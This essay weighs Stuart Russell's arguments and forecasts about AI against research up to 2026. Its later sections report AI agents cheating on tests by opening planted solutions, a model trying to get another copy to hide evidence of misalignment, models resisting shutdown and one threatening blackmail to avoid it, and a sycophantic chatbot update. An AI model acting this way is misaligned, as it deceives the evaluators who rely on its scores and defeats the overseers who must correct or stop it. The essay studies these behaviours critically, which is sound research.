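Russell's comparisons support different standards, however. The FDA approves some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work and are safe enough. A language model could in principle be approved on similar terms. In 2024 Russell asked for the stricter standard of upfront proof, and said that engineers who did their job right would not have to do any testing. Yet aircraft makers test their designs exhaustively. Legislators should know which standard they are voting for, because requiring proof would amount to a ban on today's language models, a result Russell could accept as right. Requiring trials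 would let companies keep the technology, but regulators would need tests that a model cannot detect and behave well for.

### CHAI's researchers do not all agree

The most direct challenge to the imitation argument is *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), by Michael Cohen, who has been a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. They reject the claim that even a very advanced imitator of people would threaten humanity with extinction. They argue that because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, an accurate imitator would be very unlikely to do so, and even less likely to go on to cause or allow human extinction. They also answer six opposing arguments by Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, including the argument that training might produce a scheming planner that imitates people only until it can safely stop.

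Their conclusion is narrow. A million copies of an imitator, working quickly and together, could do things no single person has done. An imitator could also lie, steal or manipulate without endangering the species, which would still be a good reason not to want it. Cohen and Hutter concede that other kinds of AI are worrying. In 2024, Cohen, Russell, Bengio and others argued in *Science* that governments should not permit sufficiently capable agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Cohen and Russell therefore agree that powerful optimizers are dangerous, but disagree about whether imitation is dangerous by itself.

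Others from CHAI, such as Dragan and Shah at Google DeepMind, have chosen to work on the models Russell distrusts. Their choice suggests that they expect safety work on existing models to achieve something, but they could still accept Russell's argument. A researcher can think language models are a poor foundation and want them to be as safe as possible while companies keep selling them. Russell studies language models too. One of the papers he cited to the Senate in December 2023, which he wrote with three colleagues, showed that a doctored image could take control of a model that accepts pictures.

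### Need an imitator have goals of its own?

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) accepts that language models can simulate goal-directed behavior, but only in some contexts, and denies that they are human-like in general. On this view, the estate agent's wish to sell belongs to the character whose letter the model is continuing, and it disappears when the letter ends and a recipe begins. Authors can likewise write characters whose desires they don't share, and in a 2026 post Anthropic describes a model that has learned only from text as "somewhat like an author" who has to understand the psychology of the characters.

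Russell concedes much of this in his account of modes. Playing characters is still a problem for a chatbot because one of the characters is the chatbot itself. When it writes "I want you to leave your wife", the word "I" refers to the machine that will send the next message, and perhaps an email. A character that lasts ten minutes can do limited harm, but an agent that works on one task for a week, rereading its own notes, could keep the same character throughout. Russell's worry therefore becomes more serious as companies give models longer tasks.

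Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also doubt that predicting people makes a machine resemble them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She has to know each of them as an individual, but she doesn't get drunk. The argument counts against Russell's claim that a model will absorb human ambitions, but it isn't reassuring, because a model that did not absorb human greed would not have absorbed human kindness either.

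*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared how people and several language models choose their own goals in a controlled setting. The models differed from one another, and none captured the full range of human exploration. This is a small piece of direct evidence that imitation does not reliably copy human goals, since reliable copying should have produced a closer match. But Russell's argument concerns strong social goals such as status and affection, which a learning task hardly tests.

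Some people who are very worried about AI think the danger comes from a different part of training. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that learning from text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that future systems will be more dangerous because they will depend less on text. If that is right, Russell's older argument about machines that maximize an objective is still the important one, and the imitation argument distracts from it.

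### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

Alignment theorists had long stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. In a 2023 essay, "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument", Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anyone could describe a situation to it and get a judgment about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He concluded that this part of the problem had turned out easier than theorists expected and that they should become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that alignment was solved.

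In an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the wish-granting device gets her out by blowing the building up. In Russell's Midas stories, too, a wish is granted literally and the result is bad. The difference with GPT-4 is that it understands the man wants his mother alive, although he never said so.

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that they had always expected a clever machine to understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. They also argued that predicting which outcomes people will call good is a different skill from choosing good outcomes, and that a powerful optimizer would look for outcomes that people would call good but that are not.

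Barnett had anticipated the first reply. He meant judgment that developers can consult and build into training, not knowledge hidden inside a machine with other goals. Having access to that judgment is an advantage over 2019, when Russell published *Human Compatible*, and it weakens the premise that a machine must work from whatever list of objectives people manage to write. But it doesn't answer the imitation argument, which is about the machine's own goals. Language models might even help Russell's program. An assistance game needs a prior over human preferences, and a model trained on what millions of people wrote about their lives could supply a far better one than engineers could write by hand.

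### Training a model to ask and defer

Developers can also try to train away the unwanted goals. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, tell the assistant to ask when a request is unclear and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. They also effectively ban indexical goals by forbidding the assistant to pursue goals of its own, such as self-preservation or gathering resources. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 likewise tells Claude to seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and it puts human oversight first. But Anthropic also hopes that Claude will hold good values as its own, which Russell's first principle would exclude unless those values amounted to serving people's preferences.

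A footnote in Russell's testimony describes assistance games as a general framework that includes training from human feedback "as a special case", which makes it harder for him to dismiss the labs' efforts. On that reading, the labs are already working on a crude version of his idea. He would reply that a model trained this way asks questions when raters would like them, whether or not it is unsure what the person wants. The companies' documents cannot settle this, because they describe what developers want the models to do, not what the models do.

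Developers can also address safety from the start of training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a doctoral thesis, tested ways to include human preferences at that stage. The most successful was a simple method that scores each piece of text for how well it fits those preferences and trains the model to imitate text given its score. Users can then request high-scoring text. Models trained this way behaved better and resisted attacks better than those trained with the other methods. This answers the complaint that safety is added afterwards, but the model still learns the bad behavior, labeled as bad.

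Practitioners also reply that no rival design can do what language models do. Russell conceded in 2024 that he was not ready to tell anyone to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game machine instead. The best demonstration of such a machine was a program that works out what a player is building in the video game Minecraft and helps. He blamed the difficulty of certifying AI systems on the companies' choice of technology, and compared the companies to an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds and then complained when regulators objected that the birds ate the passengers. But nobody has yet built a general assistant that would be the aeroplane in this comparison, so a government that followed his advice would be giving up a working technology for one that might take decades. That could still be right if the danger is as great as he thinks.

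### An experiment on where the goals come from

Researchers could test whether imitation is to blame by varying the text models are first trained on and the training that follows. They would train a set of models from scratch, half on ordinary human text and half on the same text rewritten as reports about people, so that "marry me" became "he asked her to marry him". Within each half, some models would get only basic conversational training, while others would also get a long period of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. All the models would then do long jobs in which they could gain something for themselves at the user's expense, such as money, affection or more time switched on.

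If Russell is right, models trained on ordinary text should act in their own interest more often than models that weren't, even with little reinforcement learning. If the text made no difference and self-serving behavior rose with reinforcement learning, the imitation argument would be wrong and *Foom & Doom 2* would be right about the source of the behavior. A short period of unrelated training at the end would test his claim that safety training papers over the fault. If self-serving behavior then returned only in the models trained on ordinary text, safety training had hidden the fault without removing it.

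The researchers would first have to check that both halves understood people equally well, or a difference in behavior might only reflect ignorance. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an automated grader that sorts a model's stated goals into aligned, misaligned, and harmless but human-like, such as curiosity or enjoying the work. Testing Russell's argument would instead require separating what a model seeks for its user from what it seeks for itself. The grader should also judge actions, because a model's statements about its goals may be imitation too.

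A result in Russell's favor would not necessarily justify his opposition to language models. If rewriting the training text removed the self-serving behavior and left the models just as useful, developers could keep building language models and train them on the rewritten text.

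## Predictions about how AI would be built

Russell thinks language models are the wrong foundation for safe AI. Before ChatGPT appeared, he also expected researchers to find them a poor foundation for capable AI. Several of his forecasts are specific enough to compare with what engineers and companies had done by November 2026. In the table, "general AI" means a system that can quickly learn to do well at any task people do well.

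| Forecast | Made | Due | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will swing back from end-to-end deep learning to modular systems | 2022 | About 2032 | Not yet due, but wrong so far |
| More data and computing power alone will not produce general AI | 2022 | No date | Unsettled, though scale achieved more than he expected |
| General AI needs several conceptual breakthroughs | 2019–2022 | No date | Partly overtaken |
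| Researchers will "figure out language" this decade | 2020 | About 2030 | Held, and early |
| Self-driving cars will become real products | 2020 | 2025–2030 | Held in some cities |
| Superhuman AI is "quite unlikely" within a few years | 2019 | Early 2020s | Held |
| Economic incentives will favor rigorous standards early | 2022 | Early in AI's development | Mostly failed |
| Open-weight models could become as dangerous as weapons in billions of hands | 2026 | November 2027 | Not yet due |

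### The swing back to modular systems

In *Daedalus*, Russell predicted that the pendulum would probably "swing away from a reliance on end-to-end deep learning" within ten years. He expected the field to return to systems made of separate parts with well-defined meanings, built on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would connect those parts to raw data such as images. He admitted that his view was "far from universally shared".

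An end-to-end system is a network trained to turn inputs directly into outputs. Suppose a ball rolls into the road in front of a self-driving car. An end-to-end network turns the camera image into a braking command, and it is hard to find where in the network the ball affected that command. A modular car might have one part that detects the ball, another that stores the statement "a child follows 5% of the time", and a planner that uses both. If the correct figure near a school is 20%, an engineer can change it without collecting thousands of new videos.

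That ability to supply knowledge instead of data was one of Russell's six reasons. He also thought deep learning needed too many examples and performed poorly in unfamiliar situations. In a February 2020 podcast for Carnegie Council, he said that nobody sells a picture book with two million giraffes, because a child needs only one or two. He argued that machines could learn modular representations from data, much as scientists have learned their theories, and did not want to go back to hand-written rules.

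In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an undated interview about *Human Compatible*, Russell said probabilistic programming "could be the next big wave", perhaps in combination with deep learning. A probabilistic program describes how causes produce observations, and a general algorithm then infers the likely causes from the observations. Russell had helped develop a probabilistic programming language, so his prediction was partly about his own research.

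The next big wave was language models, and Russell's own complaints are good evidence that the field has not moved back from end-to-end deep learning. In *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, published by The Indian Express in February 2026, he said practical systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, get less priority because "we are spending trillions of dollars on LLMs" (large language models). In November he told ERR Novaator that researchers had found something that more or less works and were rushing ahead with that one idea. Almost half the decade has passed, and the field relies on end-to-end deep learning more than it did when he wrote.

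His record is better on self-driving cars, which were his test case. He told Carnegie Council that a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel and should not have a serious accident in that time. A car that makes a fatal mistake in one second out of a million would kill its passenger about once a month on the same schedule. He doubted that training a car to copy human drivers could make it as reliable as the taxi driver, and preferred Waymo's method of looking ahead at the consequences of each possible action, as a chess program does.

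Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Russell had also warned that flagship projects might fail, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024. But this setback did not turn the industry against deep learning. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end network that year.

### Four missing breakthroughs

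Russell told getAbstract that general AI would require four abilities machines did not yet have: really understanding language, directing their own thinking, building new concepts on old ones, and planning over long periods. The *Daedalus* essay repeats all of these except directing their own thinking. He gave no dates, because he thinks breakthroughs are unpredictable. His usual example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

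**Language.** Russell told Carnegie Council that the 2020s would be "the decade where we figure out language". In 2022 he thought search engines might soon read almost everything people have written, understand it "in a shallow sense", and answer questions. ChatGPT arrived that November. Russell had foreseen such a product, but not the method used to build it. GPT-3 had scored 44% in 2020 on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. Such exams test knowledge as well as understanding, but Russell also changed how he described language systems. In 2022 he called their understanding "brittle and often parrot-like", and in February 2026 he called their flexibility unprecedented in the history of AI.

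Since 2024, labs have sold models that reason before they answer. In the ERR interview, Russell compared this to chess, where some moves are obvious and others need time. These models partly meet his requirement that AI systems direct their own thinking, because they can spend more effort on a hard question than on an easy one.

The clearest results are in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell said in November 2026 that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within a few days. OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts the month before, in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics", and cautioned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If Russell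 was describing that release, his figure could fall as mathematicians check the results. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said AI systems are "already better mathematicians than all the math professors". Solving problems isn't enough to support that claim, since professors also decide which problems are worth solving.

Russell considered planning over long periods the most important gap. He pointed out that AlphaGo could look 60 moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of small muscle movements, which people manage by thinking at many levels at once. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that the length of task a model could finish half the time had grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later models have gone well past an hour. These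 are mostly self-contained software tasks, however, whereas Russell had in mind a week-long project with colleagues, or bringing up children.

Of the items on the list, building concepts on concepts has held up best. A model can use a new word after reading one definition, but its network usually doesn't change until its developers train it again. The model can keep notes without becoming better at the subject.

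### Was scale enough?

In 2022 Russell called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that we "simply need" more data or computing power. GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year later, is the hardest case for his view. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, so a good part of the improvement probably came from scale. In February 2026 Russell told The Indian Express that GPT-4 could reason about things that "clearly were not in the training data". Yet that same month, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he said he had "never bought into the scaling argument".

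The word "simply" makes his claim somewhat easier to defend. Labs made models better at reasoning and long tasks partly by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which changed the method as well as the scale. There is also no agreement that anyone has built general AI. His claim therefore hasn't been shown to be wrong, but a reader who relied on it in 2022 would have been badly prepared for the next four years.

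His claim would also be hard to disprove, because any new training method can be counted afterwards as one of the missing breakthroughs. A lab could test the claim by training a model at 2026 scale using only 2022 methods. If that model came close to current ones on long tasks, most of the improvement on those tasks since 2022 would have come from more data and computing power.

Russell's newer forecasts are easier to check. In February he put the chance that the current push for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fails for technical reasons at about 75%, and predicted a "mini ice age" of another decade in AI research if it does. He also said the investment bubble would burst without further breakthroughs. Mint probably misattributed AI executives' estimate to him when it reported in November that he now thought AGI was one to four years away, which would be a dramatic reversal. Hindustan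 Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, a fuller report of the same event, attributes estimates of "2027 to 2030" (one to four years from 2026) to the heads of AI companies. It adds that Russell, as an outsider, said he did not know where the leading edge was.

The nearest-term forecast concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell thinks these models could give billions of people access to biological weapons within a year, because users could remove the safeguards and use the models to create them.

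### Standards that were supposed to come early

Russell expected economic incentives to "support the installation of rigorous standards at the early stages of AI development", because he thought a failure would harm the whole industry as well as the company responsible and its victims. He compared such standards to the automatic checks that phone applications must pass.

His reason explains why companies might want a common rule and why each might do little without one. Suppose a scandal costs an industry 100, split equally among its five firms. A safety procedure costs a firm 10 and lowers its chance of causing a scandal by 30 percentage points. On average, that saves the industry 30 but the firm only 6, so no firm adopts the procedure alone. If a rule made all five adopt it, each would pay 10 and save 30.

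Companies did write standards for themselves. In May 2024, sixteen of them promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, with thresholds each company would set. These frameworks differ greatly from the checks on phone applications, which someone other than the developer carries out. Russell said in November 2026 that the United States had only a few state disclosure requirements, and that AI companies disclaimed all liability for harm. He considered China stricter because companies there need licenses and must pass government tests.

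The events of 2026 support Russell a little more. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons after its own tests. Gilman reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after release because the model could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell welcomed support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk for Amodei's proposal to pace development, and regretted that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed.

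None of this came early, and the head of one AI company even told Russell that he did not expect governments to step in until a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", which he considered the best case. Gilman also reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said they would stop if everyone else did, as the firms in the example above would.

### Could the older methods still win?

The best defense of the modular forecast is that it is coming true in a form Russell did not describe. Companies now connect language models to search engines, calculators, programs that run code, and proof checkers. The resulting systems have separate parts, some of them built on logic. Many of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step.

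But he predicted the opposite roles for the parts. He expected explicit modules to hold the knowledge and do the reasoning, while deep learning handled perception. In a language model with tools, the network holds most of the knowledge and controls when logic is used. Google DeepMind's entries for the Mathematical Olympiad suggest that a network can sometimes do without formal logic tools. Its silver-medal system of 2024 relied on Lean for much of its work, while its gold-medal system of 2025 wrote proofs in ordinary language.

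In 2032, a fair test of Russell's prediction would be whether engineers can read the knowledge in a leading system, edit one statement, and see the system's behavior change accordingly. He was right if they can do this for most of the knowledge the system uses, and wrong if its explicit parts are used only to look things up and check answers.

In the ERR interview, Russell compares enthusiasm for language models with the mid-1980s boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. Some researchers kept working on neural networks through that boom, and without them there would be no language models now. He thinks the older methods could still prove to be the right direction in the longer term, because training a network amounts to training a circuit, and engineers stopped wiring a circuit for each calculation once they had programmable computers. Researchers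 train circuits because a small change to a program usually breaks it, which makes gradual improvement difficult. He would like them to look for programming languages in which code can be steadily improved through small changes.

This is a good argument for universities to keep studying more than one method, but it is much weaker as a forecast. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that the expert-systems bubble burst because the programs were inadequate for many of the tasks they were given. Language models, by contrast, are still taking on new tasks four years after ChatGPT. Expert systems were also modular and based on explicit knowledge, so their failure is an odd precedent for a return to such methods. In the getAbstract interview, Russell himself contrasted deep learning with earlier bubbles, saying the field now had more technical depth and methods that really worked for the right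 applications.

### Do these errors weaken the safety argument?

Russell argues that if a machine is capable enough and pursues the wrong objective, people lose control of it. Because this claim is conditional, it does not depend on his predictions about how or when engineers will build such a machine. In *Human Compatible* he compared colleagues who doubted that AI would succeed to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises to run out of gas first. With his own 75% estimate, Russell also bets that progress will stall, but he does not ask anyone to rely on it. If he has underestimated the speed of progress, the danger is closer than he thought.

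Russell's remedy depends more on his predictions about how AI would be built. The prior and the planner of an assistance game would fit naturally into the modular systems he expected, but a language model has no obvious place for either. He also wanted researchers to go through search, planning, learning and the other branches of AI, removing the assumption of a known objective from each. That plan is reasonable if researchers have several decades to carry it out, but poor if the company heads are right about 2030.

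Russell told the Hindustan Times summit that around 2020 researchers switched from building rational machines to building ones that imitate people, but his original argument about the danger of AI concerned rational machines. To apply it to language models, he needs evidence that they also pursue goals and resist correction.

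## Predictions about misbehaviour and deference, checked against language models

Researchers have looked for that evidence by putting language models in situations where Russell's theory predicts trouble. It makes four predictions that they can check:

- A system optimized for a stated measure finds shortcuts that its designers did not want.
- A system with a goal resists shutdown until it has reached the goal.
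- A system trained on people's approval gives them what they approve of, even when it is bad for them.
- A machine that is unsure what people want asks them and defers to the answer.

That theory describes explicit maximizers, whereas a language model has many tendencies learned in training and is given a task by a prompt. A model might therefore do what Russell predicted for a reason other than the one the theory gives, such as a confusing instruction or the habit of continuing a familiar kind of story.

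### Shortcuts to a high score

One way to measure cheating is to leave the answers where an AI agent can find them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 programming tasks and added to each a folder with a correct solution and the tests that would grade the agent's work. Software recorded every access to those files, so nobody had to judge from a transcript whether the agent had cheated. Five agents attempted all the tasks under five different instructions, which made 2,225 runs. These are the shares of completed runs in which they opened or changed the planted files:

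| Model | No warning | Told to avoid any vulnerability | Told to avoid an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

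The runs without a warning are the weakest evidence of misbehavior. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it, as a human contractor might reasonably do.

The general warning is more informative, because four of the five models still cheated in 12% to 25% of runs after the researchers told them to avoid any vulnerability. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more often with the warning than without it, although the difference could be due to chance. In one run, it evaluated whether using the planted solution was a hack and classified it as valid problem-solving.

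Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, because a designer who does not know about a loophole cannot forbid it by name. Russell similarly argues that people cannot write an objective that lists everything they want a machine to avoid. Four of the models almost stopped cheating once the instruction named the files. Even then, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that an order not to read the folder's contents might still allow it to run the programs inside.

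The same table is evidence against the idea that these models maximize a fixed score. A model that maximized only its test score would have copied the solution regardless of the instruction, which did not change how the tests were graded. Yet one sentence reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to zero. A more plausible account is that training rewarded the models for passing tests and left them with a tendency to use whatever helps, which a clear instruction can usually override. The timing fits this account, since half of the first offenses in the runs with the general warning came in the first quarter of the run, so the agents often weren't using the answers as a last resort.

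Russell also claims that the problem gets worse as machines optimize harder. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim by having agents write 30 programs, from a small data-file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. For example, a database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows, then fail when a single query does both.

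Every model could score nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Among programs whose reference version has fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the expected answers.

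Letting the agents keep improving their programs did not close the gap, and in several setups the gap widened. This resembles the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the proxy score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. But the more capable models had smaller gaps, which fits poorly with the claim that capability makes a bad objective more dangerous. One possible explanation is that more capable models are also better at working out what the specification is for. Another is that the gap reflects skill as well as cheating. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, but an agent that honestly tried to write a kernel and failed would also produce a gap.

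How often a model cheats can vary widely between benchmarks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that they could cheat on by writing in the expected answers or editing the test files. They saw explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behavior by those two and Google's agent. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on the same benchmark, none cheated more than 2% of the time. The same four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in a different benchmark, where the tests contradict the written instructions.

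METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It found this in June 2026 while estimating how long a task the model could finish half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated 11.3 hours. The estimate was 71 hours when it left them out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

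METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may be partly due to that wording. The cheating still harms anyone who relies on such scores, because evaluators must decide how to treat it before they can say how capable the model is.

OpenAI also shared incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that the company had noticed and reported these incidents, because this suggested it would probably notice worse ones too. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. ERR Novaator reports a similar warning from Russell, who said that agents caught stealing information had so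 far been as naive as children breaking into a bank, and that it was only a matter of time before they could hide their tracks.

### Resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research tested the prediction about shutdown. It asked 13 models to solve a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

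Palisade then added instructions to allow the shutdown. These reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task reduced its resistance only to 67%. Resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

Researchers at Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, counting anything except immediate compliance as resistance. Over 1,000 runs in each condition, the model complied:

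- 7% of the time with no instruction about shutdown;
- 84% of the time when they told it beforehand to allow a shutdown;
- 100% of the time when they said that shutdown took priority over the math problems and explained how to comply;
- 100% of the time when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

With the last two instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 runs as well. The DeepMind team also read Gemini's reasoning and found that, in a third of the runs without shutdown instructions where it failed to comply, the reasoning mentioned that the warning might be part of the puzzle. When the researchers moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, all three models always complied.

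These results are good evidence against a strong survival instinct, but Russell never said machines would need one to resist shutdown. The models behaved much like his coffee robot, resisting shutdown while they had problems left to solve and complying once they had finished. The results also support LeCun's observation that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after fetching the coffee.

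People can redirect the models more easily than the coffee robot. The robot's objective is fixed, while the models took theirs from a prompt, and another sentence in the prompt could override it. This is an advantage for the people in charge if they think to add that sentence in time. The wording also mattered. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even when DeepMind tried them in its own test. And 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, which would mean many failures in a system with millions of users.

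Thorstad argues that none of this shows that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Palisade studied one task, in which no model could do serious harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models. He suggests that the results for the other 12 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. His reading seems right when someone has clearly asked for the shutdown and explained its priority. It is less convincing for the default condition, where the three most capable models resisted in about nine runs out of ten.

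An unfinished task less easily explains the result of an Anthropic experiment. Researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when it gave them no explicit goal and said that their replacement would have the same aims. It suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup. The models may also have been imitating fiction, since a secret affair and a deadline resemble the plot of a story.

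Later studies have mostly added new kinds of test. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions one study that tests for self-preservation bias by swapping a model's role in decisions about replacing software, and another on models that act to preserve a different model. The second behavior would be odd for the coffee robot, which has no reason to protect another robot unless it needs that robot's help to get the coffee. In the paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenarios, and the paper warns that choosing "keep" does not demonstrate a motive.

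Independent replication has been limited. The DeepMind team reproduced strong resistance to shutdown using Palisade's original instructions, and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes a one-week attempt in December 2025 to rebuild the whole setup. All of these tests were staged. The nearest evidence from real use is OpenAI's disclosure to METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get around restrictions during internal work, but this is different from resisting shutdown.

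### Approval and what is good for people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small shift in weighting could be enough to favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher by 0.8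 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they measured approval again. In a trial before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the version based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

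This episode fits Russell's theory better than the shutdown tests do. The developers chose a measurable substitute for what is good for users, and training improved the substitute while harming users. This happened in a real product rather than a contrived scenario. The speed of the change suggests that it came from the new training, not from the text the model had originally learned from. But because OpenAI had changed several things at once, nobody can tell from the episode how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up reward.

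Experiments distinguish more clearly between what users approve of and what benefits them. In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make it worse for the people who gave them. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the conversation, so they do not show how long the damage lasts.

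People can also approve of something because they cannot see what is wrong with it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites research showing that when raters see only part of what a system did, RLHF can teach it to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. These raters want good work and would change their ratings if they knew more. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, the flattery was visible and people still preferred it.

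Russell recently used schoolwork as an example of the problem. ERR summarizes him as saying that children who hand difficult thinking over to a machine lose their own ability frighteningly fast, and that a good machine tutor would motivate them instead of just supplying answers. But a pupil with homework due the next day would probably give positive feedback to a machine that just supplied the answers.

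### Asking and deferring

Standard training does not give an assistant explicit probabilities for what its user might want, so researchers cannot use current products to test the fourth prediction directly. They can check whether an assistant that recognizes uncertainty acts on it.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for instance, is ambiguous because it gives no year. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the question, the models almost always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

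The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from saying "ambiguous" too often. The models were old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 among the newest. Trivia also gives an assistant little reason to ask for clarification, since a wrong guess does hardly any harm and the user can rephrase. In Russell's model, a machine should not ask when the answer is worth less than the annoyance to the user.

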